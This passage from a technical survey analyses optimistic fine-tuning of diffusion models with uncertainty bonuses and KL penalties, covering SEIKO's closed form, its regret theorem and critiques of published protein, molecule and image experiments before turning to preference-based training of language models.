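The choice of measurement times also complicates the result. Zhao and colleagues divide the rollout into quarters and independently draw four measurement times from the ends of those quarters, with each end six times as likely to be drawn as the one before. Each draw therefore has an 83% chance of selecting the finished image. In nearly half of the rollouts, all four scores would come from that image, and a scoring program returns the same score each time.

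If the code follows this description, the learned reward was trained on only about 1.6 different images per rollout, or roughly 7,500 in total. The final scores may therefore be comparable because SEIKO had more labels than it needed, rather than because noisy images are good substitutes for finished ones. Results got worse at m = 40, which leaves only 480 rollouts and so at most 480 finished images.

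Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of updates while holding the number of scores at 19,200. Four updates did almost as well as eight, but with two the aesthetic score dropped sharply. They read this as support for their theorem on LowSwitch, which they describe as a lower bound on the number of updates required. But the theorem gives an upper bound. It shows that LowSwitch never needs more than a certain number of updates, and does not cover what happens with fewer.

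The upper bound is also far from the numbers in the experiment. With N = 19,200, log N is about 9.9, so a reward class with an eluder dimension of only 10 would allow about 99 updates, even if the unknown constant were 1. The experiment did not use LowSwitch's test of fit either, since both methods updated on a fixed schedule.

Both methods used SEIKO's uncertainty bonus, and the comparison included no version without it. It therefore measures the speed of two optimistic methods but can't show whether optimism helps.

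Zhao and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on three control tasks, this time with a known reward and learned dynamics. Doubling the batch size after each update cut the number of updates from 20 to 6 on Acrobot, from 6 to 3 on Pendulum, and from 25 to 6 on CartPole. Training time fell by nearly half.

The batch schedule mattered as well as the number of updates. On Acrobot, training often failed with ten equal batches but succeeded with six growing ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that poor early data dominated the equal batches, but based on the batch sizes they list, that version would also have had only half as many new rollouts. These experiments don't test optimism either, because the algorithm trains its policy on the fitted dynamics without a bonus.

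## How is a pretrained diffusion model fine-tuned with an optimistic reward?

SEIKO, the method of Uehara and colleagues that served as the benchmark in the last section's image experiment, adds an uncertainty bonus to the learned reward and fine-tunes a diffusion model on the sum. Two KL penalties limit how far the model moves. Round i follows the labelling loop from the first section:

1. Generate a batch of samples with the current model, pᵢ₋₁. In the first round this is the pretrained model, p_ref.
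2. Send the batch to the label source and add the labels to the dataset.
3. Refit the learned reward r̂ᵢ and its uncertainty ĝᵢ to all the labels so far.
4. Fine-tune the diffusion model on r̂ᵢ + ĝᵢ, with the two penalties, to get pᵢ.

As before, only the second step uses labels.

With a linear reward model, ĝᵢ is the bonus from the section on upper confidence bounds. With a bootstrapped ensemble, the highest prediction replaces r̂ᵢ + ĝᵢ. The theory requires that, with high probability, the true reward r(x) lies within ĝᵢ(x) of r̂ᵢ(x) for every sample x that the pretrained model can produce. Uehara and colleagues call these samples feasible. The estimates can be wrong for all other samples, because SEIKO never generates them.

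We can write Uᵢ for the optimistic reward r̂ᵢ + ĝᵢ. The fourth step then looks for the model that maximises

E[Uᵢ(x)] − α KL(P ‖ P_ref) − β KL(P ‖ Pᵢ₋₁).

The capital letters stand for distributions over whole paths from noise to finished sample. As before, α is the price of moving away from the pretrained model. The new weight, β, is the price of moving away from the previous round's model, and it makes each update gradual. (This β is not the allowance that set the size of the confidence sets.)

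### The new distribution

For finished samples, the two penalties act like a single penalty. Their sum is (α + β) times the KL divergence from a weighted geometric mean of the two older models, plus a constant. If α = β, for example, a sample with probability 4% under one model and 1% under the other gets 2%, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The closed form from the first section then applies, with this compromise as the reference model:

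pᵢ(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(α/(α+β)) × pᵢ₋₁(x)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(Uᵢ(x)/(α+β)).

Developers can't sample directly from the distribution this formula defines, because they can't compute p_ref(x) for a diffusion model. Instead, they fine-tune the model's drift, which would produce this distribution if the fine-tuning were perfect.

Suppose a pretrained model can produce only three protein designs, and the laboratory has already labelled a first batch. The first round uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.

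| Design | Pretrained probability | r̂ | ĝ | New probability without bonus | New probability with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 78.4% | 55.1% |
| Uncommon | 9% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Rare | 1% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.3% | 20.3% |

Without the bonus, the rare design has weight 0.01 × e⁴, or 0.55, out of a total of 170. With the bonus, its weight is 0.01 × e⁹, or 81, out of a total of 400.

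In a batch of 500, the pretrained model would produce five copies of the rare design. Fine-tuning with the bonus would raise that to about 100, while greedy fine-tuning, which has no bonus, would reduce it to one or two. Greedy fine-tuning therefore makes the least understood design even rarer, which is how design C was neglected in the earlier example.

α matters as much as the size of the bonus, because the bonus multiplies a design's weight by exp(ĝ/α). The rare design would get 1.4% of the samples at α = 1 and nearly all of them at α = 0.01.

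The optimistic reward still depends partly on the predicted reward. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) describes a method that tilts a pretrained model towards uncertainty alone. In this example, replacing Uᵢ with ĝ would give the rare and common designs 46% of the samples each and cut the uncommon design to 8%, even though that design has the highest predicted reward.

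Unlike the bandit algorithms, SEIKO works in batches. The theorem below assumes one new sample per round, but Uehara and colleagues note that it extends to batches with minor adjustments. In practice, the model stays the same until the results for the whole batch are in, so the laboratory would still make the other eighty copies of the rare design if the first twenty turned out badly.

### From whole paths to finished samples

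The objective penalises changes to whole paths, but the closed form involves only finished samples. The link between them is that the probability of a path is the probability of its finished sample times the probability of taking that path, given where it ends. Taking logarithms splits the path penalty in two:

KL(P ‖ P_ref) = KL(p ‖ p_ref) + E[KL(P(path | x) ‖ P_ref(path | x))].

The last term, which is never negative, measures whether the new model reaches a given image by different routes.

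The reward depends only on where a path ends, so changing the path to a given sample increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The best model therefore keeps the pretrained model's paths to each finished sample and changes only how often it produces that sample, which makes the last term zero.

The same argument applies to the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. In round one, the previous model is the pretrained model, so both have the same routes. If the model from round i − 1 still has those routes, using them again makes the extra term zero in both penalties, so the routes stay the same in round i.

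As the first section noted, this works only if fine-tuning can change the distribution of the starting noise. For simplicity, Uehara and colleagues hold that distribution fixed in the practical version of the algorithm. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) explains what goes wrong when it is fixed.

Suppose half of the starting noise leads to design P or Q with equal probability, and the other half always leads to R. The rewards are 0.5 for P, 0.7 for Q and 0.5 for R, and α = 0.1. According to the closed form, Q should make up 71% of the samples. But if fine-tuning changes only the drift and stays within the routes the pretrained model could take, noise that leads to R can't be redirected to Q. R therefore stays at 50% of the samples, and Q makes up only 44%.

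In general, fine-tuning with a fixed starting distribution correctly reweights the samples that come from each starting point but can't shift weight from poor starting points to good ones. If the sampler adds no noise along the way, the starting point completely determines the finished sample. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning with this penalty then has no effect.

Their remedy is to fine-tune with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished sample no longer depends on the starting noise. All starting points are then equally good, so the closed form holds without changing the distribution of starting points. After fine-tuning, developers can go back to a sampler with less noise, or none.

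This schedule calls for infinite noise at the start. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) notes that this makes the schedule numerically unstable, so practitioners use others. For normally distributed data, the paper proves that none of those other schedules gives the exact closed form. They move the mean too little towards high reward and leave the samples too spread out.

SEIKO generates images with DDIM, a sampler commonly run without added noise. The path penalty divides by the noise level, so SEIKO must add some noise, but nothing suggests that its schedule was memoryless. The closed form is therefore best read as a description of the target, which the practical algorithm approximates only roughly.

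### Samples that the pretrained model can't produce

As the first section explained, a sample that the pretrained model never produces still has probability zero after fine-tuning, so if p_ref(x) = 0, then p₁(x) = 0. The second round multiplies powers of p_ref(x) and p₁(x), so it also gives x probability zero, and the same is true of every later round.

This restriction matters more for an optimistic method than for a greedy one. Without it, SEIKO could waste many labels on unrealistic samples, as PURE can.

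Uehara and colleagues stress that α must be greater than zero. In the theorem's schedule, β is a multiple of α, so setting α to zero removes both penalties. The optimal policy is then to produce whatever has the highest Uᵢ, feasible or not.

What if α were zero but β were not? The restriction would technically survive, since each model could produce only what the previous one could. But the pull towards the pretrained model would be gone, and the closed form would become

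pᵢ(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp((U₁(x) + … + Uᵢ(x))/β).

The exponent is a sum over rounds, not an average, so it keeps growing with the number of rounds. If β = 0.1 and one design scores 0.1 higher than another in every round, its frequency relative to the other grows by a factor of e each round, or about 22,000 over ten rounds. A positive α prevents this drift.

The guarantee is also weaker for images than it seems. The Gaussian noise in the diffusion equation gives every array of pixels some probability density, however tiny, so no image is strictly impossible. Instead, the penalty on unlikely images protects the model.

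Suppose the pretrained model gives one image a density ten billion times lower than another. Under the first-round formula with β = 0, the unlikely image becomes the more likely one if its optimistic reward is higher by more than α log 10¹⁰. When α = 0.1, the required difference is 2.3, which is too large to occur if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the estimates are reasonable. At α = 10⁻⁵, the value Uehara and colleagues use when they evaluate their models, a difference of about 0.0002 is enough. An α this small satisfies the theorem but gives little protection against images that are very unlikely under the pretrained model.

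The method is also limited because it assumes that only designs within the pretrained model's range can work. If the model has never learned to produce some excellent family of proteins, fine-tuning it with an optimistic reward will not discover that family.

### The regret theorem

Uehara and colleagues measure the value of a model with the objective from the first section:

J(p) = E[r(x)] − α KL(p ‖ p_ref).

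They compare the average value of the models from K rounds with the value of any other distribution q. If the uncertainty estimates hold in every round, then

J(q) − (1/K) Σ J(pᵢ) ≤ (2/K) Σ E[ĝᵢ(x)],

where the expectation on the right is over samples x from pᵢ. In words, the average regret is at most twice the average uncertainty about the samples that the models produce. If each round's estimate can fail with probability δ, the whole statement holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ.

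The penalty applies to both sides of the comparison, so the theorem doesn't guarantee finding the best sample when the pretrained model hardly ever produces it. At α = 0.1, for example, the penalty for concentrating on the rare design is 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46.

The proof has two parts. The first is the argument for bandits from the earlier section. When the uncertainty estimates hold, r(x) ≤ Uᵢ(x) ≤ r(x) + 2ĝᵢ(x) for every feasible sample. Replacing r with Uᵢ can only raise the value of q, and it raises the value of pᵢ by at most 2E[ĝᵢ(x)]. So the regret in round i is at most 2E[ĝᵢ(x)] plus the gap

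Gᵢ = (E_q[Uᵢ] − α KL(q ‖ p_ref)) − (E_pᵢ[Uᵢ] − α KL(pᵢ ‖ p_ref)).

It remains to show that the gaps add up to zero or less. Since pᵢ is the exact maximiser of the round's objective, any other distribution q falls short of it by (α + β) KL(q ‖ pᵢ). Moving the penalties for the previous round to the other side gives

Gᵢ = β KL(q ‖ pᵢ₋₁) − (α + β) KL(q ‖ pᵢ) − β KL(pᵢ ‖ pᵢ₋₁).

The last term can only help. Now set β = (i − 1)α in round i. The remaining terms are (i − 1)α KL(q ‖ pᵢ₋₁) − iα KL(q ‖ pᵢ), so the amount subtracted in one round is exactly the amount added in the next. Everything cancels except the first term, which is multiplied by zero, and the last, which is negative. (The theorem as printed gives an index that is off by one from this schedule, which is the one in the proof.)

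We can use the three designs to check the bound. The model from the first round has an average uncertainty of 0.15, so the theorem allows a regret of up to 0.31. Suppose the estimates for the common and uncommon designs are correct. If the rare design's true reward is 0.8, the regret is 0.003. If its true reward is 0, the regret is 0.15, but the laboratory has about a hundred labels that reveal the mistake.

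For a linear reward, the elliptical potential lemma shows that the average uncertainty shrinks roughly like d/√K. For a neural network, the theorem still holds if ĝᵢ bounds the error, but using a bootstrapped ensemble doesn't guarantee this.

Like PURE's guarantee, this one covers the average over all rounds, not the last model. The image results that Uehara and colleagues report, however, come from the end of training. Developers who wanted the guarantee could keep all K models and pick one at random for each sample. Because the penalty is convex, the value of this mixture is at least the average value of its models.

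The proof works without the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. With β = 0 throughout, Gᵢ equals −α KL(q ‖ pᵢ), which is never positive, and the same bound follows in one line. SEIKO then becomes the sampler that Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh analysed, which tilts the reference model by the latest upper confidence bound. The reason for including this penalty must therefore be practical.

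### What the schedule for β does

We can see the effect of β = (i − 1)α by working through the rounds. In round one, β is zero and the pretrained model is tilted by U₁/α. In round two, β = α, so the closed form takes the square root of p_ref times p₁ and multiplies it by exp(U₂/(2α)). Substituting the formula for p₁ gives

p₂(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp((U₁(x) + U₂(x))/(2α)).

The same step works in every round. If pᵢ₋₁ tilts the pretrained model by the average of i − 1 optimistic rewards, raising it to the power (i − 1)/i turns their average into their sum divided by i. The new factor exp(Uᵢ/(iα)) adds the latest one, so

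pᵢ(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(average of U₁(x), …, Uᵢ(x) / α).

The theorem's schedule therefore tilts the pretrained model by the average of all optimistic rewards so far. The tilt's strength stays at 1/α, and the newest estimate has weight 1/i.

Averaging across rounds makes the model stable but slow to respond to new labels. Suppose the hundred labels for the rare design are disappointing and its optimistic reward falls from 0.90 to 0.25, while the common design's falls to 0.52 and the uncommon one's to 0.64. A model that used only the new estimates would give the rare design 0.06% of the samples. The averaged version gives it 1.2%, or six copies in the next batch of 500, because the first round's optimistic rewards still have half the weight. They would still have a tenth of the weight in round ten.

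The experiments instead use a single fixed "KL parameter β" for each domain, which Uehara and colleagues list as 0.01 for proteins, 0.002 for small molecules and 1 for images. They list no α for training.

With fixed α and β, the latest estimate always has the most weight, and the weights of older ones are multiplied by β/(α + β) each round. The total strength of the tilt grows toward 1/α. If α = β = 0.1, it is 5 in the first round, 7.5 in the second and 9.4 in the fourth, with a limit of 10. With the theorem's schedule, the tilt starts at full strength.

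The proof can accommodate this, but the terms no longer cancel exactly, which adds (β/K) KL(q ‖ p_ref) to the bound on average regret. This extra term vanishes as the number of rounds K grows, but the experiments ran for four rounds. For images, with β = 1, a target q whose KL divergence from the pretrained model is 10 would add 2.5 points to the bound, on an aesthetic scale from 1 to 10.

It is also hard to tell how strongly the image model was tied to its pretrained version. If β is the weight of the penalty towards the previous round and α is close to zero, the tilts of four rounds add up. If one picture scores one point higher than another in each round, its odds relative to the other would then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the listed number is instead the weight of a single penalty towards the pretrained model, the factor is about 2.7.

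The listed bonuses are also small. The linear formula caps the uncertainty at a constant C₁, which is 0.002 for proteins and molecules and 0.01 for images. In a single round, the bonus can change the odds between two samples by a factor of at most exp(C₁/β), which is 2.7 for molecules, 1.2 for proteins, and 1.01 for images.

If the code leaves out the cap, the image bonus could be much larger and could matter. With the listed λ = 0.001, a picture whose feature vector has length 1 and resembles nothing in the data would then get a bonus of 0.32. If the code applies the cap, an exact solution would hardly differ from one without the bonus.

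### Computing the update

The optimal drift shows what fine-tuning has to learn. Uehara and colleagues derive it as

fᵢ(t, x) = (α f_ref(t, x) + β fᵢ₋₁(t, x))/(α + β) + σ(t)² ∇vᵢ(t, x)/(α + β).

The new model moves an unfinished sample x along a weighted average of the two older models' directions, plus a push along the gradient ∇vᵢ. The value vᵢ(t, x) is the expected optimistic reward from x under the best policy, minus the penalties still to come, so its gradient points towards unfinished samples with higher value. The push is stronger when the penalties are low and when the sampler is adding a lot of noise.

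Nobody knows vᵢ, so the main version of SEIKO avoids it by backpropagating through the sampling process:

1. Run the current model from noise to finished samples in short steps, with fresh random noise at each step.
2. At each step, add the squared difference between the new drift and the pretrained one, divided by 2σ(t)² and multiplied by the step length, to a running total z. Keep a second total, Z, for the difference from the previous round's drift.
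3. At the end, compute the average of Uᵢ(x_T) − αz − βZ over the batch.
4. Use automatic differentiation to find how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter this number, and change the weights in the direction that raises it.

Once the random noise has been drawn, every operation in this chain, including the reward network, is smooth or nearly smooth. The gradient therefore shows how to change each image to increase its reward. A person or a laboratory test can supply a score but not this gradient, which is another advantage of learning a reward.

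The drawback is the memory needed to store the intermediate results of all 50 sampling steps, each a pass through a large network. To fit the training onto four A100 processors, Uehara and colleagues train small adapters instead of all the model's weights, store only some intermediate results and recompute the rest, and send the gradient back through a random number of steps between 0 and 50.

That last technique biases training because the final steps almost always receive a gradient and the earliest almost never do. The model therefore learns mainly to adjust images whose composition is already settled. *Adjoint Matching* also notes that direct differentiation through long simulations can be unstable. Its method computes the reward signal backwards along each path, using the pretrained drift, and then fits the change in drift to that signal by least squares.

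The alternative is a policy gradient method such as PPO. PPO runs the model, scores the finished samples with Uᵢ minus the penalties, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely, while limiting how much the probability of any step can change in one update. It needs only the scores, not their gradients.

The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues compares backpropagation with PPO. Backpropagation trains much faster, while PPO uses less memory and also works when the reward isn't differentiable. Even a learned reward can be non-differentiable. For example, some accurate predictors of molecular properties start from fingerprints, which are lists of the chemical features in a molecule, and gradients can't pass through the step that computes these lists.

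For learned rewards, the tutorial also suggests methods that stay closer to the pretrained model. In reward-weighted training, for example, the model learns to imitate sampled steps, with each sample weighted by exp(reward/α). At α = 0.1, a sample that scores 0.3 higher counts about 20 times as much. This method doesn't need the reward's gradient, but it can't produce samples very different from those the model already generates.

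The public code, *SEIKO* by zhaoyl18, covers only the image task. It builds on AlignProp, a backpropagation method, and on DDPO, the policy gradient method described in the section on over-optimisation.

The choice of optimiser matters a great deal in practice, although in theory it shouldn't, because the objective has only one solution. Kang and colleagues repeated the image task with SEIKO's learned reward and bonuses but replaced the update with SQDF, the method that resisted over-optimisation well. SQDF takes one sampling step from a partly noisy image, uses a second network to predict the finished image in one step, and backpropagates the gradient through only those two steps instead of the whole sampling run.

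With the linear bonus, SEIKO's own update reached an aesthetic score of 7.49 and SQDF reached 7.87. The gap in prompt alignment was much wider, with an ImageReward of −1.08 for SEIKO and 1.10 for SQDF. The two objectives differ slightly, since SQDF gives less weight to early steps, but both methods use the same bonus and the same kind of KL penalty. A gap this large makes it unlikely that both come close to the closed form.

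## Does the bonus find better samples for the same number of labels?

According to the theorem in the last section, SEIKO's average regret shrinks as labels accumulate. The theorem doesn't establish whether SEIKO beats a simpler method with a few thousand labels, or how much of any advantage comes from the bonus. Isolating the bonus's effect would require comparing runs that use the same number of labels and differ only in the bonus. The first experiments, from 2024, don't include that comparison. An experiment from 2026 comes close, and using uncertainty helps a lot there.

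### SEIKO's three experiments

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on the protein and image tasks from the first section and on small molecules. The reward for molecules was drug-likeness (QED), a score from 0 to 1 that combines properties common among existing drugs. Each task had four rounds of labelling, with totals of 2,000 labels for proteins, 10,000 for molecules and 15,360 for images. Six methods received the same number of labels:

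- **Non-adaptive** fine-tuning spends every label on samples from the pretrained model, fits the learned reward once and maximises it.
- **Guidance** collects labels in the same way but leaves the model's weights alone. It uses the gradient of a fitted predictor to steer each sampling run.
- **PPO** feeds the labels straight into the model update, with a KL penalty.
- **Greedy** is SEIKO's four-round loop without the bonus and without the KL penalty.
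- **SEIKO with a linear bonus** uses the formula from the section on upper confidence bounds.
- **SEIKO with a bootstrap** uses the highest prediction from three networks, or four for images.

| Method | Protein score | Protein diversity | Molecule score | Molecule diversity | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 3.66 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 7.22 |
| Guidance | 3.62 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 5.78 |
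| PPO | 3.63 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 6.13 |
| Greedy | 3.62 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, linear bonus | 3.84 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 7.77 |

Protein diversity is the average number of amino-acid edits needed to turn one sample into another. Molecule diversity is one minus a standard measure of chemical similarity. Uehara and colleagues do not report diversity for images. The protein and molecule results are averages over ten runs, with a reported spread of at most 0.04, compared with up to 0.33 for images.

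Both versions of SEIKO outscored every other method on all three tasks. The linear version did not lose diversity, but the bootstrap version's protein samples were the least diverse of all. The protein search was also local, since two samples from any of these models typically differ by two or three edits in a chain of 237 amino acids.

### What the greedy baseline leaves out

SEIKO with a linear bonus beat the greedy method by 0.22 on proteins, 0.14 on molecules and 1.93 on images. The greedy method uses neither the bonus nor the KL penalty, so these gaps reflect the combined effect of both. Uehara and colleagues attribute the gains to both, and they report no run that keeps the penalty and sets the bonus to zero.

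Greedy also scored below the non-adaptive method on all three tasks, by almost a full point on images. This is odd, because greedy can use its early labels to decide where to collect later ones. The missing bonus can't explain this, since the non-adaptive method has no bonus either.

A more likely reason is that the greedy method updates the generator using a poorly fitted reward model early on. It makes its first update after only 1,024 image labels, while the non-adaptive method fits its reward model to all 15,360 before changing the generator. Errors in the greedy method's first fit push the generator in a bad direction, the next batch of labels comes from the altered generator, and no penalty pulls it back. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that language models often failed to recover from early over-optimisation when each round continued from the previous round's model. The molecule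 results also fit this explanation. The greedy method's diversity was only 0.74, so its later batches probably contained many similar molecules, which would have done little to improve the reward model.

If this is right, a KL penalty alone would repair much of the damage, and part of SEIKO's lead over greedy does not come from optimism. The non-adaptive method is a stronger baseline, and the linear version's lead over it is smaller, at 0.18, 0.04 and 0.95. But that comparison isolates the bonus's effect even less well, because the labelling schedule, the penalty and the bonus all change at once.

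### How large were the bonuses?

The linear bonus may also be too small to have produced most of the gain. The formula caps it at a constant C₁, set to 0.01 for images and 0.002 for the other tasks. If the code applies the cap, the bonus can reverse the order of two images only when their predicted aesthetic scores are within 0.01 of each other, and SEIKO's lead over greedy was nearly 200 times that.

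The theory asks for a much bigger constant. It is the quantity called √β in the section on upper confidence bounds, and Uehara and colleagues give it as

C₁ = B√λ + σ √(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + KB²/(dλ))).

B is an upper limit on the length of both the feature vectors and the true weight vector, and K is the number of labels. As before, σ is the noise in the labels, d is the number of features, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

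For images, with B = 1 and the listed λ = 0.001, the first term alone is 0.032 even with noiseless labels, three times the value in the experiment. With label noise of 0.1, ten features, 15,360 labels and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.25, which is 125 times that value. The paper lists no λ for proteins, but with the theorem's choice of λ = 1, the constant would be at least 1, which is 500 times the 0.002 in the experiment.

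Tuning the constant by trial is common, as noted earlier, but a bonus this small would do little exploring.

The bootstrap version has no such constant. Its bonus is the gap between the highest prediction and the average one, which is typically 0.85 standard deviations for three networks with normally distributed differences. Uehara and colleagues don't report how much their networks disagreed, so this bonus may have been much larger than the linear one. The bootstrap version also scored slightly higher on proteins and molecules, so it may be better evidence for optimism, but the greedy baseline still lacks the KL penalty.

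The protein labels came from a model trained on 33,637 sequences, the top-scoring part of a dataset of 56,086. The pretrained generator was trained on the same sequences. A high label for a sequence unlike any of these may therefore be an error. The molecule labels came from a network trained to predict QED, although software can calculate QED exactly.

### The same bonus with a different update

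The two 2025 results in the last section come from Kang and colleagues, who repeated the image task with SEIKO's learned reward and bonuses but also tried their own update rule, SQDF. The full comparison uses the same schedule of 15,360 labels and covers three runs of each method, scored on six animals that were not in the training prompts. As before, ImageReward measures prompt alignment and LPIPS distance measures diversity. DreamSim distance is a second measure of diversity. Higher is better in every column.

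| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS distance | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, linear bonus | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, linear bonus | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On images, the linear bonus beat the bootstrap by 0.40 in the original experiment but lost to it by 0.31 here, so the image results give no good reason to prefer one over the other.

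The table also shows that the images behind SEIKO's aesthetic scores matched their prompts badly and looked alike, which the 2024 image results left out. "Better samples" in the original experiment therefore means samples with a higher aesthetic score, and probably not images that a user would prefer.

Switching from SEIKO's update to SQDF raised ImageReward by more than two points with either bonus. Switching between bonuses changed it by 0.61 under SEIKO and 0.04 under SQDF, so the update rule and its settings mattered more than the choice of bonus. These runs can't show how much a bonus helps compared with no bonus, because PPO, the only method without a bonus, also has no learned reward.

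The settings account for some of the difference that Kang and colleagues attribute to the update rule. They ran SQDF with a KL weight of 1 and 20 inner iterations per round. They ran SEIKO with a KL weight of 0.01 and five inner iterations, following its public code, although the SEIKO paper lists a KL parameter of 1 for images. The weights aren't strictly comparable, because SQDF gives less weight to early denoising steps. But a penalty that is nominally 100 times stronger could explain much of SQDF's better prompt alignment and diversity, and the extra iterations could explain how it reached a high aesthetic score despite that penalty. The different weights also gave the two methods different optimal solutions, so the gap between them is weaker evidence of a failure to optimise than it first appears.

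### Changing only the use of uncertainty

The closest thing to a clean test is *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026), by researchers at Caltech, ETH Zurich and Genesis Molecular AI. They fine-tuned diffusion models to generate proteins from three families and small molecules that bind to six protein targets. In each round, the model generates 1,000 candidates, an ensemble of ten small networks predicts their rewards, and the label source scores 25 of the candidates.

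The researchers compared two ways to pick those 25, keeping everything else the same. The greedy rule takes the candidates with the highest average prediction. The other rule is a form of Thompson sampling, a randomised relative of the upper confidence bound. For each candidate, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, then takes the 25 candidates with the highest draws.

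Picking the highest draws makes the rule optimistic, even though each draw is as likely to fall below the mean as above it. If all 1,000 candidates had the same mean and standard deviation, the 25 highest draws would average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. When the standard deviations differ, the more uncertain candidates are more likely to get a very high draw.

The table gives the best reward found, on a scale set by the best and worst methods in the comparison. DDPP and VIDD are existing rules for updating the diffusion model.

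| Task and update rule | Greedy, 1,000 labels | Greedy, 5,000 labels | Thompson, 1,000 labels | Thompson, 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, DDPP | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Molecules, VIDD | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Proteins, DDPP | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Proteins, VIDD | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

In every row, 1,000 labels chosen using uncertainty gave a better result than 5,000 chosen greedily. The margin is small for molecules under VIDD, where the standard errors are about 0.03. After only 100 labels, the two rules were still level on proteins under DDPP.

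The benefit of Thompson sampling depended heavily on what the generator proposed. The researchers tested Thompson sampling and two changes to the training reward in all eight combinations of on and off. One change favours samples that the current generator rarely produces, and the other concentrates training on the top fifth of scores. After 1,000 labels, Thompson sampling raised the average best binding score by 0.26 with neither change, 0.32 with only the focus on top scores, 0.97 with only the push towards rare samples and 1.33 with both.

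Their explanation is that a selection rule can choose only among the candidates it receives. If the generator keeps producing familiar molecules, the networks make similar predictions for nearly all of them, which leaves little uncertainty for the rule to use. SEIKO could have the same problem, because its KL penalty favours samples that the pretrained model already produces often. If that penalty is strong, the bonus may have little effect.

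The gain also varied between protein families. Removing Thompson sampling lowered predicted fitness by 1.04 points on GB1, 0.28 on TrpB and 0.09 on CreiLOV. The pretrained model for GB1 had by far the least varied training sequences.

It is unclear how much of the bonus's advantage comes from accounting for uncertainty and how much comes from a weak baseline. The greedy rule used about 40% of its molecule labels on molecules it had already scored. Because the label source is a program that returns nearly the same score each time, those labels added almost no information. A greedy rule that skips known molecules would be an easy improvement, but the paper reports no test of one.

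Repeated molecules can't fully explain why greedy selection did worse. Its 5,000 labels still covered at least 2,750 different molecules, and Thompson sampling did better under DDPP with 1,000 labels. But if greedy selection had been forced to skip known molecules, it might also have escaped the region where it got stuck, so the advantage of using uncertainty is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

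Sometimes the advantage shows up in the average of the top samples rather than in the single best one. In a comparison that left out the push towards rare samples, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule found top molecules of about the same quality, but the best tenth of molecules averaged about −0.05 with Thompson sampling and −0.4 with the greedy rule. That difference would matter to a laboratory that wants many good candidates to test further.

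This experiment uses uncertainty only to choose which samples to label, whereas SEIKO adds it to the reward that the generator learns to maximise. DiBO, from *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (Yun, Om and colleagues, 2025), is closer to SEIKO because it fine-tunes a diffusion model on the ensemble's mean prediction plus γ times its standard deviation, with a KL penalty. The penalty's reference is a diffusion model trained in each round on the labelled data, with extra weight on high-scoring samples, rather than a fixed pretrained model.

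DiBO outperformed nine other optimisers on a range of mathematical test functions and simulated design problems with 100 to 400 dimensions. The other optimisers differ from it in much more than the bonus, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimism either. Yun and colleagues give a reason why the bonus and the penalty may depend on each other. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the upper confidence bound is often highest at the edges, where there are no data and the uncertainty is very large. The penalty keeps the search away from those edges. If the bonus and the penalty do depend on each other, it may be impossible to divide SEIKO's gains neatly between them, and an experiment would need to test SEIKO with both, with each alone, and with neither.

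None of these experiments used labels directly from people or a laboratory. Real labels could change the result in either direction. When measurements are noisy, measuring the same protein again is useful, so a greedy learner's repeated samples would waste fewer labels. But noise also keeps every sample's reward uncertain for longer, which makes a greedy learner more likely to abandon a good design after a few unlucky measurements, as the laboratory did with design C.

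## How is optimism applied to language models trained on comparisons?

The experiments in the last section gave every labelled sample a numerical score. Developers of language models more often collect comparisons between two answers to a prompt, so an optimistic learner has to infer rewards from choices. It also has to estimate its uncertainty about whole texts, for which the bonus formulas are hard to compute. Several methods published since 2024 avoid the formulas by building optimism into the training loss.

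### Rewards from comparisons

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x have rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the label source prefers y₁ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ is the logistic function, not a noise level. An answer one point better wins 73% of the time, and an answer three points better wins 95%. Developers fit r to maximize the probability of the observed choices.

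The formula depends only on differences in reward, so, as in *RewardUQ*, comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant. The constant usually doesn't affect the best policy, because in the closed-form solution from the first section it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor. But it is a problem for optimism, which favours reward functions that give a high value, because adding a constant raises that value without changing how well the function fits the comparisons.

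Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the closed form to train the language model without a separate reward model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α log Z(x),

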